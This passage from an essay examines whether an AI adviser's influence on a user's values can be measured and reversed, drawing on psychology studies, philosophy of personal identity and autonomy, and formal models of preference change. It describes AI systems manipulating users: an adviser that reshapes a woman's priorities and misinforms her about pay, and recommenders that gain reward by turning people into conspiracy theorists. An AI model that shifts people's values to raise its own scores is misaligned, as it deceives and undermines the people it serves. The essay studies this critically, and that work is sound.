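The company might settle for the past baseline and ask Ruth what she used to care about. People are bad at remembering this, and their mistakes tend to hide the change. In a 1973 experiment, the psychologists Goethals and Reckman asked high-school students whether schools should bus pupils to achieve racial integration. The students then discussed busing in groups that shared their view, except for one person the researchers had planted to argue the opposite. Many came to agree with the planted person. When they tried to recall their original opinions, their answers were closer to their new opinions than to what they had first said.

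Wolfe and Williams (2018) describe that experiment and report a similar one in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*. They chose 128 students who, at the start of term, had firmly believed or disbelieved that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. Seven to eleven weeks later, the students read a one-sided article, gave their current belief and tried to recall their first answer. On a nine-point scale where 1 is the firmest form of the original belief, students whose article contradicted their belief moved from 2.23 to 4.02 on average. They recalled starting at 3.58, so they recognised only about a quarter of the change (0.44 of 1.79 points).

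The contradictory article probably caused most of the error, though forgetting alone would also make firm answers look milder in retrospect. The researchers had assigned the articles at random, and students whose article agreed with them had started at almost the same point, 2.06, and recalled it as 2.48. Students who remembered their article better were no better at recalling their old belief.

Warning people that their current views bias their memory of earlier ones doesn't seem to remove the bias. In *Historical narratives about the COVID-19 pandemic are motivationally biased*, Sprengholz, Henkel and colleagues (2023) asked people to recall answers they had given earlier in the pandemic, and what they recalled depended strongly on their current views. Telling them about this bias did not significantly improve their accuracy, and neither did tickets in a €100 prize draw. In a later study,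 the chance of a €25 bonus for an accurate answer reduced the bias but didn't remove it. If Ruth tried hard, she could probably recall her earlier values a little more accurately than in her first guess.

Her memory is also likely to be least reliable if she has changed a lot. The UCI School of Social Ecology describes research on political events in which people whose feelings and views had changed more remembered their initial feelings less accurately.

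The company couldn't simply correct for a known bias, because people don't always remember their old attitudes as closer to their present ones than they were. In *Self-serving biases shape the relationship between future thinking and remembering of elections*, Kamala Harris voters remembered being more hopeful before the 2024 election than they had been, and Trump voters remembered being more pessimistic. One theory is that people reconstruct an old attitude from their present one and their beliefs about how much they have changed. If so, telling Ruth that an AI had changed her might lead her to remember being a more devoted daughter than she was.

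Most of these studies concern opinions, feelings and expectations, and people may remember their deepest values better. Ruth knows that she turned down two jobs, but she may now think she did so out of guilt, and her memory can't show whether she thought so at the time. The same problem weakens the values questionnaire in the London psilocybin trial.

### What someone would have to record beforehand

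The alternative is to record a person's values before the influence begins. Ruth signed up for help with her savings, so to have such a record, the company would have had to ask every new customer about their family, work and ambitions in case the adviser later affected their values.

A standard questionnaire could supply part of the record. One version that Schwartz and Cieciuch tested in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* covers 19 values and measured 15 reliably in the vast majority of groups. But a score for "caring" wouldn't show how much pay Ruth would give up to live near her mother. The record would also need difficult choices between things she values, with her reasons in her own words. It should separate the four layers that Kanwal and Tran distinguish, so that a passing want doesn't count as a value. It should describe her job, home and friendships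 too, since these affect whether a restored value would last.

Asking a person once would not be enough, because people sometimes answer the same moral question differently on different days. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. When nearly everyone agreed about a pair of patients, individuals hardly ever changed their answers. On controversial pairs, they departed from their usual answer about 10–18% of the time. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found similar instability (6–20%) among 404 people. Ruth's choice between a promotion and her mother resembles the controversial cases, so a single answer from before she met the adviser might not have been her usual one.

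Asking more often creates a different problem because, as Kanwal and Tran write, "elicitation is itself an intervention in preference formation". They cite research in which people's preferences depended on whether researchers asked them to choose, rate or price the options, and in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their preferences had been weak or uncertain. If a questionnaire made Ruth choose between her career and Sunday lunch before she had seen them as rivals, it might start the change it was meant to detect. Some participants in the study by Keswani and colleagues seemed to consider fewer factors as the sessions went on, perhaps because they had got used to the task.

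The company should also not show Ruth her old answers until she has answered again. Hart, Russell and colleagues (2022) report in *Information about Past Beliefs Influences Current Beliefs* that reminding people of their earlier beliefs affects the beliefs they state now. If Ruth saw her old answers first, she might shift her new ones towards them to seem consistent, and the company would mistake that for a recovery.

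### The smallest change a test can detect in one person

Even with a good record, some of the difference between two scores is noise. Suppose the family questionnaire has a standard deviation of 10 and a test-retest reliability of 0.8, meaning that the scores of people whose values haven't changed correlate at 0.8 between two sittings. The typical error in one score is then

10 × √(1 − 0.8) ≈ 4.5 points.

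A difference between two scores contains the error of both, so its typical error is

4.5 × √2 ≈ 6.3 points.

Even if Ruth's values had not changed, her two scores would differ by up to 1.96 × 6.3 ≈ 12.4 points in 95% of cases. Only a larger difference counts as a reliable change at the usual 95% level. Mahjabin and Baten used this kind of threshold to decide whose intellectual humility had reliably changed.

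The fall from 60 to 40 is easily large enough for the test to detect. But suppose the company's treatment has brought Ruth's true level back to 55. She is still 5 points short, and a retest would detect this only about one time in eight. If the retest missed it, the company still couldn't show that the shortfall was gone. It could honestly report only that any remaining difference was too small for the test to detect.

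A reliability of 0.8 may be generous. In the Dutch survey, the correlation for a typical value was about 0.53 after one year and almost the same after three. If real change had caused most of the reshuffling, the correlation should have fallen noticeably in the extra two years, so much of it was probably noise. The threshold depends heavily on this:

| Reliability | Typical error of a difference | Smallest change that stands out |
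|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 8.8 |
| 0.8 | 6.3 | 12.4 |
| 0.53 | 9.7 | 19.0 |

With a reliability of 0.8, averaging four sittings before the influence and four after the reversal would halve the threshold to 6.2 points if the errors were independent. They might not be, since a bad month at work could affect all four sittings in a set. More sittings would also give Ruth more chances to remember her answers or rethink her values while answering.

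However precise the test, a clear 20-point fall shows only that Ruth changed, not that the adviser changed her.

### Why finding no difference doesn't prove a return

A retest that finds no significant difference from Ruth's old score doesn't show that her earlier values have been restored. The worse the questionnaire, the less likely it is to detect a difference, so a company could pass every customer by using a bad enough test.

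In an equivalence test, the person claiming a return has the burden of proof. Before seeing the results, the testers choose a tolerance, which is the largest remaining difference they would consider unimportant. They then calculate a range of plausible values for the true difference, usually a 90% confidence interval, and accept the return only if the whole range falls within the tolerance.

Suppose the tolerance is 5 points and Ruth scores exactly 60 again. With one sitting before and one after, the range is about 10.4 points either side of zero (1.645 × 6.3). This is wider than the tolerance, so she fails even though her scores match. With five sittings each time, the range would shrink to about 4.7 points either side and she would pass. If her average were 2 points off, she would need thirteen sittings each time.

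Sprengholz and colleagues found that neither the warning nor the small prize had a significant effect on recall, but equivalence tests did not establish that the effects were negligible, so the results were inconclusive. In the later study, they also asked people what time of day they had taken the earlier survey. An equivalence test showed that the larger bonus made no meaningful difference to how much the current time influenced people's answers.

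The testers must set the tolerance in advance because almost any result can count as a return if the tolerance is generous enough. With a tolerance of 15 points, Ruth would pass after a single matching retest. The right tolerance might be the smallest difference that would change one of her real decisions, such as whether to take a job far from her mother. Testers can't derive that figure from statistics, and someone other than the company should probably choose it.

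### A trial of reversal

The fairest test of the guarantee would randomise people twice. Researchers would recruit people who were about to start using an adviser and measure their values several times in the weeks before they started. For six months, a random half would use an adviser that encouraged independence and the rest would use one that discussed only savings. The researchers would then give a random half of each group the company's reversal treatment and the other half neutral conversations of the same length. They would measure everyone's values again straight afterwards, a year later and ideally after five years.

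They might find these average scores for closeness to family, which are invented:

| Adviser for six months | Afterwards | Before | A year after treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraged independence | Reversal | 60 | 60 |
| Encouraged independence | Neutral conversations | 60 | 52 |
| Savings only | Reversal | 60 | 71 |
| Savings only | Neutral conversations | 60 | 64 |

In the first row, the reversal removed two-thirds of the influence's lasting effect. People who received neither the influence nor the reversal had risen to 64, which is the counterfactual baseline. People in the first row were still 4 points below it, and they would have been 12 points below it without the reversal. The company could nevertheless advertise their result as a perfect return to the past baseline.

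The third row is more troubling because the treatment raised scores by 7 points in people who had nothing to reverse, almost as much as the 8 points in the influenced group. That would make it mostly ordinary persuasion in favour of families, and a company that gave it to a customer whose values the adviser had never changed would be inducing a new value change.

To have an 80% chance of showing that the influenced and treated group had returned to within 3 points of the counterfactual average, the trial would need about 190 people in each group to finish. This assumes a standard deviation of 10 and a true difference of zero. Keeping that many people could be difficult. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, only 132 of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks completed all five sessions, even though the sessions took at most two weeks. If people who had moved away and loved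 their new lives were the most likely to stop answering, the reversal would look more successful than it was. The researchers could also skip the first round of questions for a random subset of participants, to see whether the questions themselves had changed anyone's values.

The experiment on biased writing assistants had some of these features, but the influence lasted for only one short essay rather than months of advice. An ethics committee might reasonably object to a longer trial if it meant changing people's priorities for six months without knowing whether anyone could change them back. Participants would have to agree in advance to an adviser that might influence their values, which could make them more guarded than Ruth was. Researchers would normally explain the influence as soon as it ended, but the explanation might reverse some of the change, so they would have to give it to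 every group or delay it.

Participants would also have to be free to refuse the reversal, and some who liked their new priorities surely would. The researchers should still count those who refuse as members of their assigned group. If they counted only the people who accepted, they would learn how well the treatment works on people who want to go back, and Ruth may not want to.

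## Whether the changed person must agree to go back

Ruth is glad she moved. If the company offered to restore her old priorities, she would refuse. The company promised to reverse the change if she or someone acting for her asked, and so far only her sister has. But before Ruth opened the app, she would probably have been dismayed to learn how she would change. Philosophers often call a person before and after such a change her earlier and later selves. Usually this is shorthand for one person at two times, though some mean it more literally.

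If a woman would have approved of a change beforehand and is glad of it now, neither her past nor her present self wants to reverse it. If she would have objected beforehand and regrets it now, both want it reversed, and only the practical obstacles remain. Even then, someone should check what she regrets. She might be sick of the city but still care most about independence, in which case she needs a different job and can keep her values.

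The two selves can also disagree. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet but will hate it if he becomes one. His earlier self would approve of the change, but his later self objects to it. Most people would let him give up poetry, since his later self is the one who has to live as a poet.

Ruth's case is the reverse, because she would have objected to the change beforehand but is content now. This pattern isn't always sinister. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit described a man who put off having children because he didn't want to become boring, like his friends who were parents. He then had a child, became boring in the same way, and was happy. Nobody would think of changing him back, so anyone who wants to change Ruth back against her will has to explain how her case differs.

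### The authority of the present self

Doctors must ultimately defer to a patient's own decisions while the patient has the mental capacity to make them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*. Someone else decides only when the patient can't, and then usually tries to work out what the patient would have wanted. Ruth has a demanding job and can explain why she likes her life. By this rule, her refusal settles the matter, and her sister has no right to ask on her behalf.

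This rule favours thorough influence. If the adviser had moved Ruth only halfway, she might feel torn and ask for her old priorities back. Because it moved her further, she doesn't ask. The guarantee would therefore be least useful to the people who had changed most, and a company would never have to honour it if its product left every user happy with the change.

This is a serious defect in the guarantee, but it may not justify overriding Ruth. Her old values had causes too. Perhaps she stayed near home partly because her mother praised her for it. If outside influence on a value cancelled a person's authority over it, nobody would have authority over any of their values. Ruth's sister would have to show what was wrong with this influence in particular.

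### Instructions signed in advance

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. In a Ulysses contract, someone likewise authorises others to overrule her later wishes. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Ruth's family might ask the same about her if she had once signed a form saying, "If I stop putting my family first, change me back, whatever I say."

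Psychiatrists face real versions of this problem. Futility Closet's *The Ulysses Contract* (2014) retells the case of J.S., a patient who agreed to join a trial of an experimental drug and later refused to continue. The research unit's lawyers decided that his earlier consent didn't override his refusal, so the unit withdrew him. Once he was back on his usual antipsychotic medication and learned what had happened, he begged for another chance.

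*Ulysses Contracts in psychiatric care* defends such contracts for people with severe episodic illnesses who have relapsed before and know what to expect. It argues that competence comes in degrees, so a patient who refuses treatment may pass the usual test of competence and still be less competent than she was when she signed. The restrictions these contracts impose are also temporary. Neither point applies to Ruth, who thinks as clearly as ever and whose family wants the reversal to last.

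The hardest contracts to justify are those that override a competent change of mind. Bielby calls them "competence-insensitive" in *Ulysses arrangements in psychiatric treatment*. In *Binding the Self*, Franklin-Hall (2023) proposes that in such cases an earlier decision has authority only if it expresses the values a person still has better than her present decision does. J.S. plausibly met this condition, since he seems to have wanted the treatment both before and after the episode in which he refused it.

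Carroll and colleagues describe a woman named Alice who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order her a burger. If Alice still values her health and is just hungry, Franklin-Hall's condition supports refusing. If she has decided on reflection that years of careful eating weren't worth it, her earlier instruction no longer applies. The assistant would have to work out which is true, and the company that runs it might prefer one answer.

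On this account, an advance instruction can hold people to values they still have, but it loses its authority when those values change, which is when the company's customers would need it. Values rarely vanish, so Ruth's sister could fairly reply that Ruth still loves her family and only gives that love a lower priority than before. But the sister would then have to show that the old instruction fits Ruth's present values, taken together, better than Ruth's own account of them does.

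### A promise to an earlier self

Parfit (1973) makes a more sympathetic case for the earlier self in *Later selves and moral principles*. In his example, a young Russian in the nineteenth century expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks. By middle age he has lost his ideals, and he asks her to revoke the document.

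Usually, the person who received a promise can release the person who made it. Parfit allows an exception when something clouds the recipient's judgement. If you promise not to give a friend cigarettes, you can ignore his begging, because addiction has affected his thinking. But the Russian is of sound mind, so his wife can consider herself still bound only if she thinks the man releasing her is, in some sense, not the man she promised.

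Parfit thinks this could be reasonable if being the same person over time consists in psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and lasting character traits. These connections come in degrees, and when few of them remain, we might speak of a later self. The wife may feel bound to the young man she married, as she would to a dead friend whose children she had promised to help.

Ruth's sister might have felt the same if Ruth had once made her promise never to agree to sell the house. But the Russian's wife can keep her promise by refusing to consent to a change in who owns some land, without turning her husband back into a socialist. To keep a promise to restore Ruth's values, the company would have to alter the mind of the woman who exists now.

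Parfit's own reasoning counts against that, because he finds it plausible that people can't make commitments for their later selves, just as they can't make them for anyone else. If Ruth has changed too much to release the company from its promise, her earlier self had no right to sign her up for treatment. If she hasn't, she is the person who gave the instruction, and she can cancel it.

After eight months, the changed person probably hasn't become a different person, since she remembers nearly everything she did before and most of her character is the same. But Sebo (2014), in *The Just Soul*, argues that even your day self and your night self, who share nearly everything, can be separate units of moral concern. If so, binding your later self raises a question of justice between the two selves, and it would be odd if the one who happened to act first always won.

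### The dispute over dementia

The best-known argument about earlier and later selves concerns people with dementia. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a woman who prizes her intellect leaves written instructions not to prolong her life if she develops Alzheimer's disease. Once she has the disease, she no longer cares about her intellect and enjoys gardening and music.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought doctors should follow her instructions. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying an afternoon, from critical interests, which concern whether the things a person cares about actually happen. A sailor who loved his wooden boat has a critical interest in its preservation, and others can serve that interest after he dies. In the same way, Dworkin thought, the woman still has an interest in avoiding a life she considered degrading, even after she has stopped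 understanding that interest.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected that a decision made today can affect only the patient's present and future, so doctors should ask what is best for the patient now. In *Advance Care Planning*, she also lists barriers to informed choice, people's limited ability to predict their quality of life with dementia, and possible discrimination against the later self. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she argues that letting patients with dementia die when nothing clearly threatens their well-being would conflict with accepted duties to vulnerable people.

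The two disagree about the woman with Alzheimer's, but neither gives Ruth's earlier self authority over her. Dworkin's argument applies only to people who have lost the ability to act on their own convictions. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska would protect more people. She holds that the present self keeps her authority as long as she can still value things, even if she needs help to act on those values. Others suppose that severe dementia replaces one individual with another, but still conclude that if the new individual is a person, letting the old one run her affairs would violate her rights.

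The comparison with dementia is incomplete, because the company, unlike a disease, may well profit when a customer is pleased with her adviser. Writers on dementia mostly ask what the later self is capable of, and have little reason to ask how she acquired her values.

### Consenting to an unfamiliar life

The value of an advance instruction also depends on how well the person understands what she is refusing. L. A. Paul, whose work Jacobs applied to psychedelics, argues that some experiences are transformative in two ways. They teach people what something is like when they couldn't have learned it any other way, and they change what people care about. In Paul's best-known example, someone has the chance to become a vampire. All the vampires she knows recommend it, but their approval reflects the tastes they acquired when they changed, and she can't imagine what being a vampire is like. She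 can't choose by estimating how much she would value each life, because she can't make that estimate for life as a vampire and doesn't know whether to use her human tastes or her future ones.

This argument makes Ruth's consent doubtful too. The company could have asked her at the start whether she would want a reversal if she came to put her career first. She might have said yes, but she had never lived that way and would have been judging it by the values that the experience would later change.

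If Ruth agreed to a reversal, her consent would partly be a guess. She has lived with her old values before, but never as someone who had once left her family, and she may misremember what she used to care about.

Ullmann-Margalit used the term "big decisions" for choices such as whether to marry, emigrate or have a child. These decisions transform the people who make them and can't be undone, and people know both facts when they decide. The option they rejected continues to matter to them afterwards. They have no neutral standard for choosing, because they rank the options differently before and after the change. Ullmann-Margalit contrasted big decisions with drifting, in which people change the course of their lives through small steps without facing the decision as a whole.

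Ruth mostly drifted into her new priorities. She asked for help with her savings and then answered a question or two each evening. By the time she signed the hospital's contract, her priorities had already shifted in a way that made it attractive, so the company had no obvious moment to ask whether she agreed to change. A guarantee could make such drifting more likely, because people who think they can always go back have less reason to stop and consider how they are changing.

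These doubts make anyone's advance consent count for less, but they don't give Ruth's sister or the company authority over the decision. Neither has lived Ruth's new life or knows what going back would be like for her.

### Weighing one self against the other

Instead of putting one self in charge, we could give weight to both. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that people choose for their changing selves somewhat as a group chooses for its members, by taking a weighted average of how their past, present and future selves value each outcome. Suppose Ruth's old and new values would score a year of each life, out of 10, as follows:

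| Life | Score by her old values | Score by her new values |
|---|---|---|
| At home, with her old values restored | 9 | 3 |
| In the city, with her new values | 4 | 8 |

If Ruth's old values get a weight of *w* and her new ones get 1 − *w*, going home scores 9*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 6*w*, and staying scores 4*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 4*w*. Going home scores higher if *w* is more than 0.5. Ruth had her old values for decades and has had her new ones for months, which might be a reason to give the old ones more weight. But she may live another forty years, and the values she holds in those years depend on this decision.

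The philosopher Krister Bykvist studied choices of this kind, such as that of someone who knows she will wish she were single if she marries and wish she were married if she doesn't. Bykvist argues that when you decide what to do for your own sake, you should ignore how you would have felt about a life if you had never led it. This suggests judging each of Ruth's possible lives only by the values she would have while living it, which gives home a score of 9 and the city 8.

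That is a slim margin to base a treatment on, and it requires comparing how strongly two selves feel, with no common scale for doing so. The comparison would also be easy to manipulate. If the company's treatment left Ruth slightly more enthusiastic about family life than she had ever been, the score for going home would rise and seem to justify the treatment.

### The problem in mathematical form

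Carroll and colleagues generalize the problem by modifying the Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice. The ordinary model has a set *S* of situations, a set *A* of actions, a rule *T* that gives the probability of each next situation, and a reward function *R* that scores every step. The best plan has the highest expected total score. Using the same *R* throughout amounts to assuming that people's preferences don't change.

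A dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, adds a set Θ (theta) of states of mind that the person could be in, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. It has five parts:

⟨*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, *R*_θ⟩

At step *t*, the person is in situation *s*ₜ and state of mind θₜ, and the AI takes action *a*ₜ. The rule *T*(*s*ₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, θₜ, *a*ₜ) now gives the probability of each combination of next situation and state of mind, so the AI's action can change the person as well as her circumstances. *R*_θ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) is the score she would give the step if her state of mind were θ. The same step can therefore have different scores under different states of mind, as a year at home does for Ruth.

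If no plan is best by every state of mind the person could reach, Carroll and colleagues call the problem "normatively ambiguous". The numbers alone can't resolve it. One can retell the story of Bob, whom a system turns into a conspiracy theorist, with details that make the influence seem welcome, while leaving the mathematics exactly as it was. Someone has to decide whose scores count. The paper compares eight ways to do so:

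| Objective | Whose scores count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person as she is at each step (θₜ) | It can pay to make her easier to satisfy |
| Final | The person as she is at the end | It can pay to make any change she ends up liking |
| Initial | The person as she was at the start (θ₀) | She may get stuck with old preferences or end up miserable |
| Natural shifts | The person she would have become without the AI | It can still pay to influence her, and the AI can't help her improve on that path |
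| Constrained real-time | The person as she is at each step, but the AI may not alter how she develops | The AI may have almost nothing it can do |
| Myopic | The person as she is now, looking one step ahead | Quick forms of influence still pay, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged | One state of mind chosen as the correct one | Someone must choose it, and pursuing it can still change her |
| ParetoUD | Every state of mind she could reach | Often only inaction is allowed |

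If we score each step by Bob's final preferences, influencing him becomes the best plan with less planning ahead than in the real-time version of his story. The man he becomes would score even the first exposure at +100, so a system that looks only one step ahead would do best by converting him.

Judging by the initial state protects Bob but harms Derek. An AI that pursues Derek's original ambition will make him a poet and keep him one, even though he scores every further step at −10 once he is one. It also changes his preferences, although its objective was to serve his original ones.

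Changing how far ahead a system plans doesn't solve the problem either. A recommender that looks only one step ahead will show people clickbait, because they click now and lose trust later. Planning further ahead can correct this, but it also lets the system change people in ways that raise its scores only later. Carroll and colleagues prove this for simple cases in which a person has two possible states of mind and can move from the first to the second but not back. In these cases, a system that maximizes the sum of real-time scores will always change the person if it plans far enough ahead and the changed person would give clearly higher average scores than the unchanged person ever could.

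ParetoUD is their most cautious proposal. It accepts a plan π only if every state of mind the person could reach scores it at least as high as doing nothing:

*EU*_θ(π) ≥ *EU*_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ.

Here *EU*_θ(π) is the expected total score of plan π under state of mind θ, and π_noop is the plan of doing nothing. Among the plans that pass, the AI picks one that can't be made better for any state of mind without becoming worse for another.

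In Ruth's case, this rule would have prevented the original change. Before she used the adviser, doing nothing would have left her at home, which scores 9 by her old values, while moving her to the city scores only 4. But doing nothing now leaves her in the city, which scores 8 by her new values, while taking her home scores 3. Because the outcome of doing nothing has changed, the rule also prevents the company from changing her back.

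Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers face a tradeoff between caution that often leads to inaction and difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without first working out a theory of how to do it. A friend of Ruth's would probably ask her what she wanted, and would have no commercial interest in the answer.

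### Approval from the person the AI has changed

Kanwal and Tran also think that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction. One of their alternatives is a test of reflective endorsement, which asks whether a person approves of what happened when she looks back. Let τ (tau) be the whole course of her dealings with the AI and θ_T her preferences at the end. The test measures her dissatisfaction with τ, judged by θ_T, and requires it to stay below a small tolerance ε:

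*D*_refl(τ; θ_T) < ε.

This would catch an AI that satisfied people's passing cravings and left them with regret. But the AI can affect both quantities in the brackets. It can lower a person's dissatisfaction by treating her well, or by turning her into someone satisfied with how it treated her. Ruth looks back with her new values, sees that the city scores 8 and home would score 3, and has no complaint, so the adviser passes.

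A forced reversal could also pass the test. If the company restored Ruth's old values against her will and got her home, she would look back with those values, score home at 9 and the city at 4, and perhaps thank the company for ignoring her. Both leaving her alone and overruling her would pass, so the company can't use the test to choose between them. The result also depends on when Ruth is tested, as Kanwal and Tran acknowledge. For example, she might be content at 42 and full of regret at 50.

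Besides endorsement, Kanwal and Tran use a limit on the AI's influence. At each step, they compare the person's expected preferences with those she would have under some reference policy. The AI must keep the difference within a maximum at each step and within a total budget over time. This could have stopped the adviser from shifting Ruth's values so far, however pleased she was afterwards.

Whether to reverse the change depends on the reference. Suppose that restoring Ruth's old values would move her by 20 points and that the company measured her monthly for a year. If the reference is Ruth left alone from today, restoring her immediately uses 12 × 20 = 240 points of the budget and leaving her alone uses none. If the reference is her counterfactual baseline, and the treatment would return her exactly to it, restoring her uses none and leaving her alone uses 240. Kanwal and Tran leave the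 choice of reference open, and nobody can observe the counterfactual baseline for one person.

Another of their conditions limits conflict between the layers of a person's motivation. It would probably favour leaving Ruth as she is, because her values, plans and daily life now fit together, and restoring only her old values would make them conflict with her current plans and daily life.

### How the change came about

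We could examine how the change happened instead of asking the person's earlier or changed self to decide. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that some value changes are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems should neither cause the illegitimate ones nor prevent the legitimate ones. Nora Ammann, a researcher who has developed this view, judges legitimacy by how far the person directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

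Ammann describes a man who finds jazz boring but suspects he is missing something, listens attentively for weeks, and comes to love it. A woman comes to love jazz because she joined a cult that uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love it. Both acquire the same harmless taste, yet only the woman seems to have been wronged. Ammann also describes someone whose love of jazz began with videos chosen by a recommendation system, and considers this case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

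Ruth's case is closest to the recommendation system case. She could have closed the app on any evening, and nobody set out to change her. But she had asked for help with her savings, she may not have noticed her priorities shifting, and the adviser misinformed her about pay. So she differs from Ullmann-Margalit's contented father, who knew what parenthood might do to him and chose it anyway.

Ammann offers the account only as a starting point. Being able to stop can't be essential, because nobody can stop halfway through becoming a parent. The account is also hard to apply to a change with several causes, like Ruth's, which her own experience of the city now helps to sustain. If the company reversed the whole change, it would also take away what she had learned by unobjectionable means.

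People also aren't entitled to reverse a change just because it was made by a bad process. If the woman left the cult still loving jazz, her family could be furious with its leaders and she might sue them, but her family shouldn't remove her love of jazz without her agreement. That would be wrong for the same reason the first change was, because she wouldn't have directed it and couldn't stop it.

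A reversal therefore has to meet the same standard as any other change in values, so someone as competent as Ruth has to agree to it. The company also owes her an honest account of how its adviser influenced her, since she can't direct a process she doesn't know about. If she hears that account and still wants to stay as she is, her sister can't consent to the reversal for her. If she decides to go back, she will be choosing a life she can't fully foresee, so she should be able to stop the treatment partway.

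## Whether restored values would be the person's own

Suppose the reversal works perfectly. Ruth puts her family first again, as strongly as before and for the same reasons, and every test result matches the record of her values from before she met the adviser. Her restored attachment to her family may still lack something, because the original grew over forty years and this one came from a company's treatment.

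On historical accounts of autonomy, or self-government, whether a value is a person's own depends partly on how she acquired it. On structural accounts, it depends only on how her values and desires fit together now. A banknote's status depends on its history, since even a perfect copy is counterfeit if someone other than the government printed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether moral responsibility also depends on the past in this way.

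### Ann and Beth

The best-known argument for the historical view comes from the philosopher Alfred Mele. *Autonomy and the Problem of Socialisation* (Killmister) retells his example of Ann and Beth, two philosophers in the same department. Ann works very long hours and has given up her other interests, while Beth wants a rounded life and limits her work. The dean would like Beth to be more like Ann. In the version in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014), he hires psychologists who find out what motivates Beth, then brainwash her into working harder and remove whatever was stopping her. Beth now has the same values as Ann. Most people feel that Ann governs herself and Beth doesn't, and since nothing in their present minds explains the difference, Mele looks for the explanation in their pasts.

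Mele calls a value "compelled*", with an asterisk to mark a technical sense, if it meets four conditions. An outside force gave the person the value without going through her own capacity to reflect and judge. She can't get rid of the value or weaken it. She didn't arrange the process herself. And any other attitudes she has or ever had that would support her endorsing the value were themselves compelled*.

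Beth's new diligence meets all four conditions, but Ruth's restored devotion does not, even if the company gave it to her in her sleep and she can't shake it off. If she ordered the treatment, she arranged the process, and even if she didn't, she used to have attitudes that supported putting her family first. So the formula counts against what the dean did to Beth, but not against restoring Ruth's old values, even secretly.

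### Whether Ruth would have rejected the process

John Christman's test sets a stricter standard for the company. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes its original conditions. A desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. The test also requires that nothing stopped her from reflecting on herself, and that her reflection was at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

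The same value can pass this test when a person first acquires it and fail when it is restored. If Ruth had noticed at 25 how Sunday lunches and her mother's praise were shaping her, she probably would not have objected. But if the company secretly restored the value while she was happy in the city, a clear-headed Ruth would have objected had she known. The company could therefore return Ruth exactly to her past baseline and leave her with a value that is less her own than the one she lost.

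Ruth's agreement would change the result. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), Christman argues that, for any process thought to destroy autonomy, we can imagine someone who autonomously wants her choices formed that way. If Ruth understood the treatment and asked for it, the value it gave her would count as her own under his test. Her consent would therefore affect whether the value is hers, as well as whether the company may proceed.

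Christman later changed the test. The newer version, as Weimer (2009) explains in *Beyond History*, depends on how the person would respond now if she reflected at length on the value and knew how she had acquired it. The value fails the test if she would feel alienated from it. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Politics of Persons*, this means that she feels constrained by the value and firmly wants to repudiate it.

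Like Kanwal and Tran's test of reflective endorsement, this version could approve a secret restoration, because the restored Ruth does the reflecting. Weimer similarly suspects that it can't handle cases like Ann and Beth, because the answer depends on the person's present state of mind. Killmister defends Christman by pointing out that someone who has absorbed only some new norms can still judge them by her other beliefs and values. Ruth, for example, may always have hated people arranging her life behind her back. But she could be furious with the company without wanting to love her mother any less, and then her love would pass the test.

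### Whether endorsement is enough

In passages that Mele (2025) quotes in *Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argues that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, and it fits well with the rest of his mind, "it really does not matter how he got that way". Frankfurt was writing about free will and responsibility, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, writers on autonomy have adopted his account. By this standard, Ruth's restored values are her own, because she wants to be at her mother's table and is glad that she wants it.

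Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, defends a similar conclusion using a version of Beth whom manipulators turn into a psychological double of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert argues that if she then maliciously injures someone, the victim can reasonably blame her, because blame is a response to ill will and her ill will is real. The same should be true of goodwill. If the restored Ruth drives for three hours because her sister is ill, her concern is real, and her sister has good reason to be touched by it.

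But the structural view also counts Ruth's city values as her own, since she wholeheartedly endorsed those too. The company could then claim only to have replaced one set of Ruth's own values with another. It would lose its best argument for the treatment, which is that it makes her herself again.

A company that could restore a value could presumably also make Ruth approve of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes this as a standard objection to endorsement accounts. Someone who manipulates a person's desires may also manipulate her judgements about them, and checking those judgements against still higher ones leads to an infinite regress. Requiring all her attitudes to fit together doesn't help, because someone could manipulate an entire life into a coherent whole (Christman 1991).

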